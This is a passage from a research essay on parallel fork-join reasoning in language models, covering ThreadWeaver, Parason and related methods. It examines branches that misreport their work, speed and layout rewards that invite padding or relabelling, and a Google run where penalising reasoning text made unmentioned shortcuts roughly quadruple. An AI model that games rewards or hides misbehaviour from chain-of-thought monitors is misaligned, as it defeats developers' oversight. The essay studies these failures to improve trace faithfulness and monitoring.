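Branches that run at the same time aren't necessarily separate either. In *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025), several workers solve a problem together and can read each other's text as they write it. A worker could drop an approach because another had just found the answer. This can prevent duplicated work, but it makes agreement between workers weaker evidence, because one may have copied the other. The finished texts also don't show how much of the others' text a worker could read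 when it wrote a particular sentence, because that depends on how far the others had got.

### Whether branches follow their outlines

Separate requests control what a branch can read, but they don't make it do the task in its outline. ThreadWeaver's failure case, on the number of zeros at the end of 42!, raises this problem. Before the first fork, the model has already worked out that the answer is the exponent of 5 in 42!, and plans to calculate it by adding ⌊42/5⌋, ⌊42/25⌋ and so on. Lian and colleagues then print two forks, with a short summary in place of each branch:

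| Branch | Outline | Summary of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Fork 1, branch 1 | Apply the formula to 42! | 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 |
| Fork 1, branch 2 | Test the method on smaller factorials | 10! has 2 zeros and 25! has 6, as expected |
| Fork 2, branch 1 | Count the multiples of 5 directly | Eight multiples, plus an extra factor from 25, give 9 |
| Fork 2, branch 2 | "Optionally" count the factors of 2 | 21 + 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 39, more than enough |

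In these summaries, every branch does what its outline says, whereas Lian and colleagues describe both branches as doing both jobs. Each summary is only a sentence or two long, so the summaries may leave out the repeated work. The description could also be wrong, but this seems less likely because the researchers had little reason to invent a fault in their own system. Settling the question would require reading the full branches.

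If the description is right, the outlines would mislead anyone who used them as an index. For example, a reader looking for the test on smaller factorials would go to branch 2 and miss the same test in branch 1.

Branches can duplicate work in this way without reading each other. Both branches had the formula and both outline entries, but neither could see whether the other had done its part. Biju and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Skeleton-of-Thought, an older method in which a model divides a question into parts once and then answers them in parallel. When they used it with a reasoning model, the parts often depended on each other, so the branches repeated calculations they couldn't see in other branches. Skeleton-of-Thought generated 11,538 tokens per problem on MATH-500, compared with 3,622 for SPRINT. Tasks can still depend on each other when their branches are kept apart, and a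 branch that needs a result it can't see has to work it out again, guess it or do without it.

The second fork in the 42! example has a different weakness. Its branches could read everything from the first fork, including the answer 9. The direct count of multiples is a sensible check, but the expected total was already in the model's context. The word "optionally" is also misleading, because the orchestrator starts a branch for every outline entry, so the model could skip the count of factors of 2 only after that branch had begun.

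The trained model's outlines are still better evidence of planning than those in the converted training data, because the model writes them before the branches. Each outline describes what the model is about to do, though the model may then do something else.

### What the requests leave open

If the branch for 3 in the 20! problem contains "6 + 2 + 0 = 8", we can tell from the request that the model didn't copy the 8 from a sibling branch, but not whether it did the sum.

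The model may have computed the exponent before the fork without writing it down. Branches share the stored states of the earlier text as well as its words, and those states can contain information that the words don't express. Probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1 could often predict an answer long before the trace gave it. If a model has reached an answer by the time it writes the outlines, every branch may be able to use it. The branches could then look like separate derivations of a result the model already had.

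We can still use a record of the requests to show that some statements are false. If a branch running in parallel mode includes the claim that it compared its result with its sibling's, that claim must be false, because the request didn't include the sibling's result.

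## How rewards for speed and appearance change the trace

Imitation teaches a model to write in the fork-join format but doesn't reward it for finishing sooner. ThreadWeaver and Parason therefore add reinforcement learning that scores each attempt on both its answer and its layout. Korbak and colleagues describe a safeguard that applies when training scores only the final answer, and these methods give it up. Because the score also depends on token and branch counts, a model can raise its score by rearranging or padding the trace without reasoning any better.

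### A bonus for a shorter longest path

Lian and colleagues give ThreadWeaver one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A correct answer also earns a speed bonus:

```
ratio = 1 − (longest path ÷ total tokens)
bonus = 0.5 × ratio, up to a maximum of 0.2
```

The longest path is the text the model has to write in sequence, meaning everything outside the branches plus the longest branch in each group. Suppose a correct answer takes 10,000 tokens and has a longest path of 7,000. The ratio is 0.3 and the bonus is half of that, so the attempt scores 1.15. The bonus is capped at 0.2, which it reaches when the ratio is 0.4. A wrong answer earns no bonus, so it always scores less than a correct one, however fast it is.

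The ratio measures how much of the text ran in parallel, which isn't the same as how soon the answer arrived. Here are four ways of reaching the same correct answer:

| Trace | Total tokens | Longest path | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace above | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 tokens moved off the longest path | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 redundant tokens added to a short branch | 11,000 | 7,000 | 0.18 |
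| A shorter solution with no branches | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The second trace gets a larger bonus than the original because it finishes sooner. The third also gets a larger bonus than the original, but because it repeats itself, and the user waits just as long. The last trace finishes first but gets nothing extra. The formula therefore gives a model an incentive to present its work in branches even when a short sequential solution would be faster.

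ThreadWeaver's training also gives every token in a trace the same credit. If one branch finds the answer and another repeats it, both become more likely. Lian and colleagues show mathematically that this follows from scoring the trace as a whole, and ordinary reinforcement learning on answers works the same way. But a branch that makes no difference to the answer should gain nothing on average from the correctness reward. The speed bonus changes this, because a redundant branch raises the ratio whenever it doesn't lengthen the longest path.

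### How a small bonus can dominate training

During training, ThreadWeaver's model attempts each problem eight times, and the attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. The usual version of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, and four earn a bonus of 0.10 while the other four earn 0.12. The differences from the average and the standard deviation are all 0.01 in size, so the division turns the differences into +1 and −1.

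Suppose that on another problem four attempts score 1.10 and the other four are wrong and score 0. The differences from the mean are 0.55 in either direction and the standard deviation is 0.55, so dividing again gives +1 and −1. The model would learn as much from a trivial difference in layout as from the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

Lian and colleagues noticed this and removed the division. They trained a model each way and compared the results on AIME24:

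| | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 79.9% |
| Total tokens | 30,100 | 21,100 |
| Longest path | 18,700 | 16,900 |
| Total ÷ longest path | 1.61 | 1.25 |

The model trained with the division looked much more parallel, but it was less accurate and its longest path was 1,800 tokens longer. It wrote 9,000 more tokens per problem, and its average ratio of about 0.38 would earn nearly the maximum bonus. One would expect these results if the model had learned to pad its branches. Lian and colleagues treat the result as a problem of balancing two rewards, and some of the extra text may have been real attempts at the problem. Either way, the amount of parallel structure in a trace is a poor measure of whether that structure improved accuracy or shortened the longest path.

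### What ThreadWeaver's developers checked

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Lian and colleagues write that they "did not see clear evidence" of it in ThreadWeaver. Their concern was that a model might open many redundant branches to inflate its speed bonus. They give three reasons why this was unlikely: the model had learned sensible ways to divide problems from its training examples, each trace was limited to 40,000 tokens, and the bonus was small and capped.

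These are good reasons to expect little extreme padding, but Lian and colleagues don't report how many branches they examined or how many were redundant. The duplicated work in their failure case, the problem about zeros at the end of 42!, is a milder redundancy, which they attribute to weak instruction following. The speed bonus may also have contributed, since it rewards duplicated work in a branch that would otherwise be short, but one example isn't enough to tell.

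A comparison with a model that had reinforcement learning on the same problems but reasoned sequentially gives a better idea of what the branches achieved. These are average token counts for two of the six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Sequential model | ThreadWeaver, total | ThreadWeaver, longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 24,600 | 27,300 | 24,000 |
| Minerva Math | 10,600 | 8,400 | 7,300 |

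On AIME25, ThreadWeaver wrote 2,700 more tokens than the sequential model to shorten the path by 600. Lian and colleagues explain that outlines add text and that branches repeat work because they have no access to one another's text. They therefore recommend judging speed against a sequential model. On Minerva Math, the path was 3,300 tokens shorter, but the branches accounted for only 1,100 of those tokens, and the rest came from writing less text overall.

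Lian and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning without parallel rollouts, so the model presumably wrote its training attempts from left to right, with earlier branches visible to later ones. Accuracy on AIME24 was 78.4% and the longest path was 17,300 tokens, compared with 79.9% and 16,900 tokens for the full method. Keeping branches separate during this stage made little difference to either measure. A developer who looked only at accuracy and path length could easily miss that a model had learned to use results from earlier branches in later ones when running sequentially.

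Reinforcement learning can also weaken unrewarded behaviours. The self-trained model closed its parallel groups correctly in 77.0% of responses before this stage and 72.4% after it. For the version without self-training, the figure fell from 56.4% to 41.9%, which Lian and colleagues call a slight decrease. They explain that this training optimises for answers and efficiency, not for closing the groups. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a branch follows its outline, so a model could stop following its outlines without lowering its reward.

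### Paying for subtasks and trials

Parason's reward goes further by paying for the branches themselves. Zhang and colleagues score each attempt with this formula, where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

```
reward = −1 + 2C × (1 − α × z(longest path)
                      + βs × z(share of tokens in subtask branches)
                      + βt × z(share of tokens in trial branches)
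                      + capped speed bonus)
```

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a trace is above or below average. The weight α sets the penalty for a long path, and βs and βt set the rewards for subtasks and for trials, which are competing attempts at something uncertain. Without the speed bonus, a correct answer whose trace is average in every respect scores 1. If its share of trial tokens is one standard deviation above average and βt is 0.1, it scores 1.2. A wrong answer scores −1, so correctness still matters far more than layout.

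When all the attempts at a problem are correct, only layout and speed affect their relative rewards. Because the shares are expressed in standard deviations, small differences can earn the same bonus as large ones. The cap applies only to the speed bonus, so putting more of the text into trial branches keeps raising the reward.

The effect on layout was large. After imitation alone, 69.3% of traces contained at least one parallel block, and with the strongest trial bonus the figure was 98.8%. Zhang and colleagues averaged the following results over AIME24, AIME25 and MATH-500:

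| Training | Traces with a parallel block | Longest path | Total ÷ longest path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% | 14,100 | 1.27 | 78.3% |
| βt = 0.1, α = 0 | 98.8% | 15,700 | 1.71 | 80.4% |
| βs = 0.025, α = 0.1 | 53.7% | 13,400 | 1.34 | 79.0% |
| βs = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 96.5% | 14,300 | 1.74 | 78.0% |

In the second row, the model's longest path was 1,600 tokens longer than after imitation alone, although the measure that Zhang and colleagues call acceleration rose from 1.27 to 1.71. The model put a larger share of its text into branches, but it also wrote roughly 50% more text. The extra work may have been worthwhile, since accuracy rose by about two percentage points, but the wait was no shorter than before reinforcement learning.

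The last two rows differ only in the size of the subtask bonus. Nearly all the traces contained a parallel block with the larger bonus, compared with just over half with the smaller one. The larger bonus also made the longest path 900 tokens longer and lowered accuracy by one point. Much of the additional structure apparently improved neither speed nor accuracy on these benchmarks, as one would expect if part of the reward's effect was on presentation.

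Another result suggests that the bonus also changed the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested models on AIME24 with a limit on the length of the longest path. At 2,048 tokens, the model trained with βs = 0.1 scored 34.7%, while the one trained with βs = 0.025 scored 16.7%, almost the same as imitation alone. At 8,192 tokens, the scores were 60.3% and 45.2%. The gap nearly closed at 24,576 tokens, with scores of 75.7% and 73.2%. A change of headings couldn't double accuracy under a tight limit, so the larger bonus must have led the model to do more useful work early in the path, probably by using branches to fit more computation into the same limit.

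*Divide-and-Conquer CoT* describes a similar gain for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to hand subtasks to parallel workers. Imitation reduced the model's accuracy significantly. Several stages of reinforcement learning then restored it to about the original model's level, with a longest path 35–40% shorter. Padding can't explain that reduction, because it is measured against the original sequential model's path rather than the new model's own total.

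A model can therefore learn to divide its work more effectively and still describe the division inaccurately. Parason is particularly vulnerable to this because the model writes the labels that determine its bonus. With only the trial bonus switched on, the model could earn a larger bonus by exploring more alternatives, writing longer trials, or labelling a necessary subtask as a trial. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy, path length and the number of traces with parallel blocks, but relabelling would not change any of these.

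### Penalising what a trace admits

Rewards that depend on what the text says have a worse record on faithfulness. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

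Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run. The run was not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the best evidence that pressure on the reasoning text caused the drop in mentions.

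If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the figures can be combined. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end:

```
Unmentioned at the start:   100 × 0.112 = 11
Unmentioned at the end:     126 × 0.364 = 46
Mentioned at the start:     100 × 0.888 = 89
Mentioned at the end:       126 × 0.636 = 80
```

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. A monitor reading the traces could still have found something in most cases, but a developer counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

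By 2025, researchers had seen that including a monitor's judgement of the reasoning in the reward can improve a model's behaviour under light optimization pressure, but that with heavier pressure the model can learn to misbehave without writing about it.

Unlike Google's penalty, ThreadWeaver's speed bonus depends on where tokens are, not on what they mean. Suppose the 10,000-token trace from earlier contains a 15-token sentence admitting to a shortcut. Under a penalty for admissions, deleting that sentence could remove the whole penalty. Under the speed bonus, deleting it from the longest path would raise the score by about 0.0002, and deleting it from a shorter branch would lower the score by about 0.0005. Deleting any other 15 tokens from the same place would have the same effect. The Google result is therefore a warning about rewarding text in general, not a forecast for ThreadWeaver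 or Parason.

Speed rewards could still make traces less informative by accident. Parason's penalty on the longest path favours leaving out anything that doesn't help the model reach the answer, which may include admissions and remarks about doubtful assumptions. A reward for branches that look independent would be closer to Google's case. A model running in sequential mode could earn it by deleting "as before" while still using the earlier branch's result.

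### Monitorability across training

Evidence about monitorability at other stages of training is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents greater monitorability as a side benefit of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. OpenAI has also found that models become worse at controlling what they write in their reasoning with more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. It associates low control with high monitorability, because a model that can't easily shape its trace may also be less able to hide things from a monitor. Neither result concerns rewards for parallel structure, but they suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make traces less useful.

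Longer-term trends are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A model with better pretraining may therefore write down less of its reasoning even if nobody penalises the trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that its Astra model's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

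This makes the effect of a speed reward harder to measure. If a developer compared a new parallel model with an older sequential one, a drop in monitorability could come from the stronger starting model rather than the reward. A fair comparison would start from the same model and vary only the reward. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they changed the size of Parason's bonuses and measured accuracy and speed.

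*Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. A reward that shortens a trace could therefore make it less useful to a monitor, while one that adds branches could make it more useful, though a branch that repeats its sibling may not help because it adds no information. ThreadWeaver generated about a fifth less text than the sequential model on Minerva Math and about a tenth more on AIME25, so its speed reward could affect monitorability differently even between two sets of mathematics problems.

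## Ways to make structured traces more faithful, and how to test them

Most misreports in a restructured trace arise because an annotator model imposes branches on reasoning that happened in sequence. Developers can avoid this by training on reasoning that was originally parallel. They can also have a program calculate the answer from the written structure, or reward traces that help a reader predict what the model will do.

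### Data that is parallel from the start

In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) generated training traces with a conventional search program instead of a source model. The program solved Countdown puzzles, handing some of its partial results to separate child searches. Pan and colleagues then trained a small model (228 million parameters) from scratch on 500,000 of these traces.

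Suppose the target is 27 and the numbers are 22, 26, 31 and 53. The parent might start one child from 53 − 22 = 31, with 26 and 31 still unused, and another from a different first step. The first child can find (53 − 22) ÷ 31 + 26 = 27 and return it. Each child receives only its parent's message, and the parent receives only what the children return.

The program searched the branches separately and recorded its own steps, so nobody has to guess at dependencies or rewrite the text. This avoids misreporting order, independence and authorship. The parent's text still omits what a failed child tried, because that child returns no solution path. Saving the children's texts would fix that. But the records describe the program's search, and the model trained on them may compute its answers differently. The method also works only where a program can already solve the problem.

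For *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) collected six separate solutions to each of about 6,200 problems, some from existing datasets and the rest from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each training example presents several solutions to one problem as parallel paths. No path could borrow from another, and no outline reveals later ideas, so the paths don't misreport order, independence or foresight.

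The join is less trustworthy. In the published training example, it reads "By analyzing multiple reasoning processes above, I concluded that", followed by the answer. That sentence is false, because Wen and colleagues took the answer from the dataset and no model analysed the paths to write it. They also describe no check that any path reached the same answer. The trained model repeats the sentence word for word at the end of its published solution to a lottery problem.

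When the trained model runs, the software stops every path as soon as one finishes. With eight paths, the join may therefore describe an analysis of seven unfinished attempts. Stopping early gave the best accuracy on AIME24, 48.1% compared with 42.5% when all paths ran to the end. With two paths, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.8%, compared with 25.9% for voting between two answers, which amounts to picking one at random. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model integrates information from both paths. But the model could instead be copying the answer from the finished path, which would beat a random choice if the first path to finish is more often right. Removing the unfinished path before the join would help distinguish these explanations.

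Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produce its own training data:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers in a fork-join format. The model writes from left to right, so later branches can read earlier ones.
2. A filter keeps traces with a correct answer and a valid format, and the model trains on them with the branches hidden from each other.
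3. Reinforcement learning continues with the branches running separately, and now rewards only correct answers.

Like ThreadWeaver's self-training, this rules out misreports of authorship and foresight. But unlike ThreadWeaver's branches, stage 1 branches can use a result from an earlier branch, and the filter won't catch this. Stage 2 would then train the model to write that result with no visible source, like the unexplained 84 in the triangle example. Stage 3 may partly correct this, because a branch without a number it needs is more likely to lead to a wrong answer, but Wu and colleagues don't measure whether it does.

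They do report that all of the model's solutions used parallel reasoning, compared with 46% to 76% for Multiverse-32B, depending on the benchmark. This shows that the model ran branches, but the branches may not have done separate work. In one published example, the model must find the angle at which two altitudes meet in a triangle with angles of 54° and 52°. The third plan already gives the formula, 180° minus the remaining angle, and all the branches can read the plans. Each branch ends with 180° − 74° = 106°, and the join describes this as agreement between different strategies.

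The model then opens a new branch to verify the result with another method. The attempt goes off track, but the model writes that "no contradiction arises from the other approaches" and keeps the answer. The join then labels the result "internally verified". The paper abbreviates these branches, so the full versions may contain more checking, but the visible text doesn't support that label.

### Graphs that a program executes

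Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained models to write a graph of calculations, which a program then executes to get the answer. Suppose Karl has 5 cards, Ryan has 20 more than Karl, and Ben has 10 fewer than Ryan. In simplified form, the graph for Ben's cards is:

```
a = 5
b = 20
c = a + b
d = 10
e = c − d
```

The program returns 15, and that answer has to come from the graph. With an ordinary trace, the answer may not depend on the written steps. The links also show accurately which inputs each operation used, because the program gives each operation only the inputs listed for it. But the model still writes the graph one token at a time, and it may choose the operations to fit an answer it already has. The graph also can't represent doubts or failed attempts, so it records a solution without the search that led to it.

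To test whether models use their graphs, Senatorov and colleagues trained versions that also write an answer of their own. They compared its accuracy with that of the executed graph, then edited the graph and asked for a new answer. A model passes the edit test on a problem only if its answer matches the graph both before and after the edit. These are averages for four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, after supervised training and then after reinforcement learning (RL):

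| Dataset | Accuracy gap, supervised | Accuracy gap, RL | Edit test, supervised | Edit test, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM (generated word problems) | 1.0 points | 0.2 points | 44.0% | 48.2% |
| MATH | 1.7 points | 0.4 points | 21.4% | 40.2% |
| ProofWriter (logical proofs) | 11.8 points | 3.5 points | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| GSM8k+ (altered word problems) | 28.4 points | 31.9 points | 0% | 0% |

The smaller gaps are weak evidence, because the reward in this experiment included points for answers that matched the graph. It is harder for a model to pass the edit test just by writing two answers that agree. After RL, Llama 3.2 3B's answers on iGSM matched its graphs 97.7% of the time, but it passed the edit test on only 50.3% of problems. Senatorov and colleagues say their models tend to derive answers from the graphs. The improvement on MATH suggests the models moved in that direction, but they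 still failed the edit test on most MATH problems.

Some failures may be arithmetic mistakes rather than signs that a model ignored its graph. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) developed the edit test in *Breaking the Chain*, using tasks such as grading an answer with a checklist, where a fixed rule turns the checklist into a score. When models passed the checklist to a tool instead of calculating the score themselves, the gap between how often the score matched the checklist before an edit and how often it matched both before and after fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. When predicting a program's output, however, larger Qwen models seemed to ignore the edited trace and work from the program itself. The largest model's answer matched its original trace 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time.

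The zeros for GSM8k+ also have two possible explanations. Senatorov and colleagues gave the arithmetic signs new meanings in these problems. If plus meant "add the numbers and subtract 2", the graph above would give 13 instead of 15. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer to 44.3% of the problems, but its own answers were right only 0.2% of the time and matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time. The model may have recalled memorised answers, as Senatorov and colleagues conclude, or it may have worked through its graph using the ordinary meanings of the signs, which would also give the original answers. Testing redefined signs on newly written problems, which the model couldn't have memorised, would help to distinguish these explanations.

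The method is much less accurate than free-form reasoning on some tasks. Its average accuracy on MATH was 19%, compared with 61% for ordinary RL with free-form reasoning, a gap that Senatorov and colleagues partly attribute to memorised solutions. On ProofWriter it reached 61%, compared with 48% for supervised training on graphs, so it can work outside arithmetic. But it needs tasks with explicit steps and links, which judging the quality of an essay, for example, lacks. GPT-4o also wrote the reference graphs for the three arithmetic datasets, and the reward is higher for graphs that share values with them. A model could therefore learn GPT-4o's way of dividing up a problem, although removing that part of the reward made little difference to accuracy on GSM8k+.

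### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write traces that help a reader predict their behaviour. They ran a model on a question with a hint and again without it. A second model, the simulator, read the question, trace and answer from the hinted run and predicted the answer without the hint:

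```
score = 1 if the simulator's prediction matches the model's actual answer
        0 otherwise
```

If a trace scores 0, the model rewrites it to say that the hint influenced the answer. The rewritten trace becomes a good training example only if the simulator then predicts correctly, and the original becomes a bad one.

One question was whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last donut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed without mentioning the suggestion. After training, it gave the same answer, but first argued that most people would find the act unacceptable and wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view.

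On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model wasn't just blaming a hint every time. But the method barely helped with hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. On more general changes to a question, prediction improved by only about 2 percentage points, and training on hints didn't carry over to them.

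These results show that rewriting a trace doesn't have to make it less faithful. Restructuring pipelines typically keep a rewritten trace if its answer and format are right, whereas Hase and Potts keep it only if it predicts behaviour. A pipeline could apply a similar filter to branches by removing one and having a simulator predict whether the answer will change. But a trace can predict behaviour without describing the computation behind it. For example, the model may have deferred to the user without ever weighing the moral argument.

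Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general objective based on self-consistency, meaning agreement between a model's responses to related inputs:

maximise: ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency

Consistency is 0 if the responses have the required relationship and −1 if they don't, and λ sets its weight. To apply this to traces, a developer would change the factor described as decisive in the trace and check whether the answer changed as the trace implied. Pres and colleagues argue for this approach but don't report new experiments.

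They acknowledge that a model could satisfy such an objective in unhelpful ways, for example by answering so cautiously that it never contradicts itself. They also cite a finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Similarly, if a developer rewards a model that writes fork-join traces for giving the same answer in parallel and sequential mode, a model that ignores its branches would get a perfect score. The developer would also have to test whether the branches affect the answer.

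### A proposed matched experiment

The experiment described here is a proposal. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same solved problems, using four versions of each trace:

| | Original wording | Annotator's wording |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | A: source trace | B: paraphrased trace |
| In branches with outlines | C: original text in branches | D: fully restructured trace |

The main comparison is between A and D. Comparing A with B shows the effect of the annotator's style, while comparing A with C, or B with D, shows the effect of the branches and outlines. All four groups should use only problems whose traces convert successfully, so that the groups have the same problems and number of examples. Restructured traces are longer, by about 7% in ThreadWeaver, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with equal numbers of tokens.

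Researchers should first train every group with all the earlier text visible, because hiding the branches from each other is a separate change. They could then retrain C and D with the branches hidden. They would also need several training runs per group to separate the effect of the data from chance. Wu and colleagues came close to part of this design by training parallel and sequential models on the same problems, but they compared only accuracy and speed.

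To measure hint disclosure, the researchers would count how often the trace acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 changed answers per group, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. If hints change 35% of answers, as Hase and Potts found for one model and set of hints, each group would need about 1,000 questions. Judges should see the traces without branch markers, in case the format affects their decisions. They should also compare traces of similar length, because a longer trace has more room to mention a hint. In one of Hase and Potts's experiments, RL without rewriting increased the average trace from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

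Editing the branches would show whether the model uses them. Suppose the question is how many divisors 20! has. The answer comes from adding 1 to each prime's exponent and multiplying the results:

```
Original exponents:             19 × 9 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 41,040
Exponent of 3 changed to 7:     19 × 8 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 36,480
```

The researchers would change the exponent of 3 from 8 to 7, delete everything after the branches and let the model continue. An answer of 36,480 would show that the model used the edited result. An answer of 41,040 would be ambiguous, as in Jia and Mu's tests, because the model might have corrected the error. In groups A and B, the researchers would make the same edit in the passage that calculates this exponent. A program could do the final multiplication in all four groups, so that arithmetic mistakes don't look like unfaithfulness.

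The effect of deleting a branch should depend on whether it is what Zhang and colleagues call a subtask or a trial. If a subtask is deleted, the model should redo the work or fail, but deleting a failed trial may change nothing. Swapping the order of two independent branches shouldn't change the answer. Deleting a single branch may also have no effect if other branches reach the same answer. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that the majority answer among parallel attempts typically settles long before the longest ones finish, so researchers should also delete agreeing branches as a group.

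Researchers could also compare the join's answer with a simple vote among the branches, as *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) does. If the model is often right when most of its branches are wrong, it is probably using more than their final answers, though it may have solved the problem again.

To measure how well outlines match branches, judges would receive both in shuffled order and try to pair them. With two branches, guessing would succeed half the time, and judges should do little better if both branches did both tasks, as in the failure case Lian and colleagues describe. Only C and D have outlines, so the natural comparison is with how well judges pair the outlines and branches in the training data.

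C and D can also run in both parallel and sequential mode. The researchers would start both modes from the same outlines, sample several answers in each and compare them problem by problem. They could also check how much a result in one branch depends on seeing another branch. With the earlier invented probabilities for the triangle's area, the difference in log probability is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, and it is 0 for a result that is equally likely either way. Measuring only the results, rather than every word, would keep repeated phrasing from counting as dependence.

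| Measure | Would suggest harm | Would count against harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hint disclosure | Lower in C than A, and in D than B | Nearly the same in all four groups |
| Edited results | Answers follow edits less often in C and D | Answers follow edits at least as often in C and D |
| Outline match | Judges do little better than guessing | Judges do about as well as on the training data |
| Two modes | Results depend on branches that the text presents as separate | Results are about as likely with other branches hidden |

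The outline and mode tests show whether a model's branches are what they appear to be, but A and B have no equivalent, so only hint disclosure and the edits can show whether restructuring made the model less faithful than ordinary training would have. If B and D both scored below A on these measures while C did not, the annotator's wording would be the likely cause, and a pipeline with lighter edits might avoid the harm. A lack of significant difference would be weak evidence against harm unless the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that mattered.
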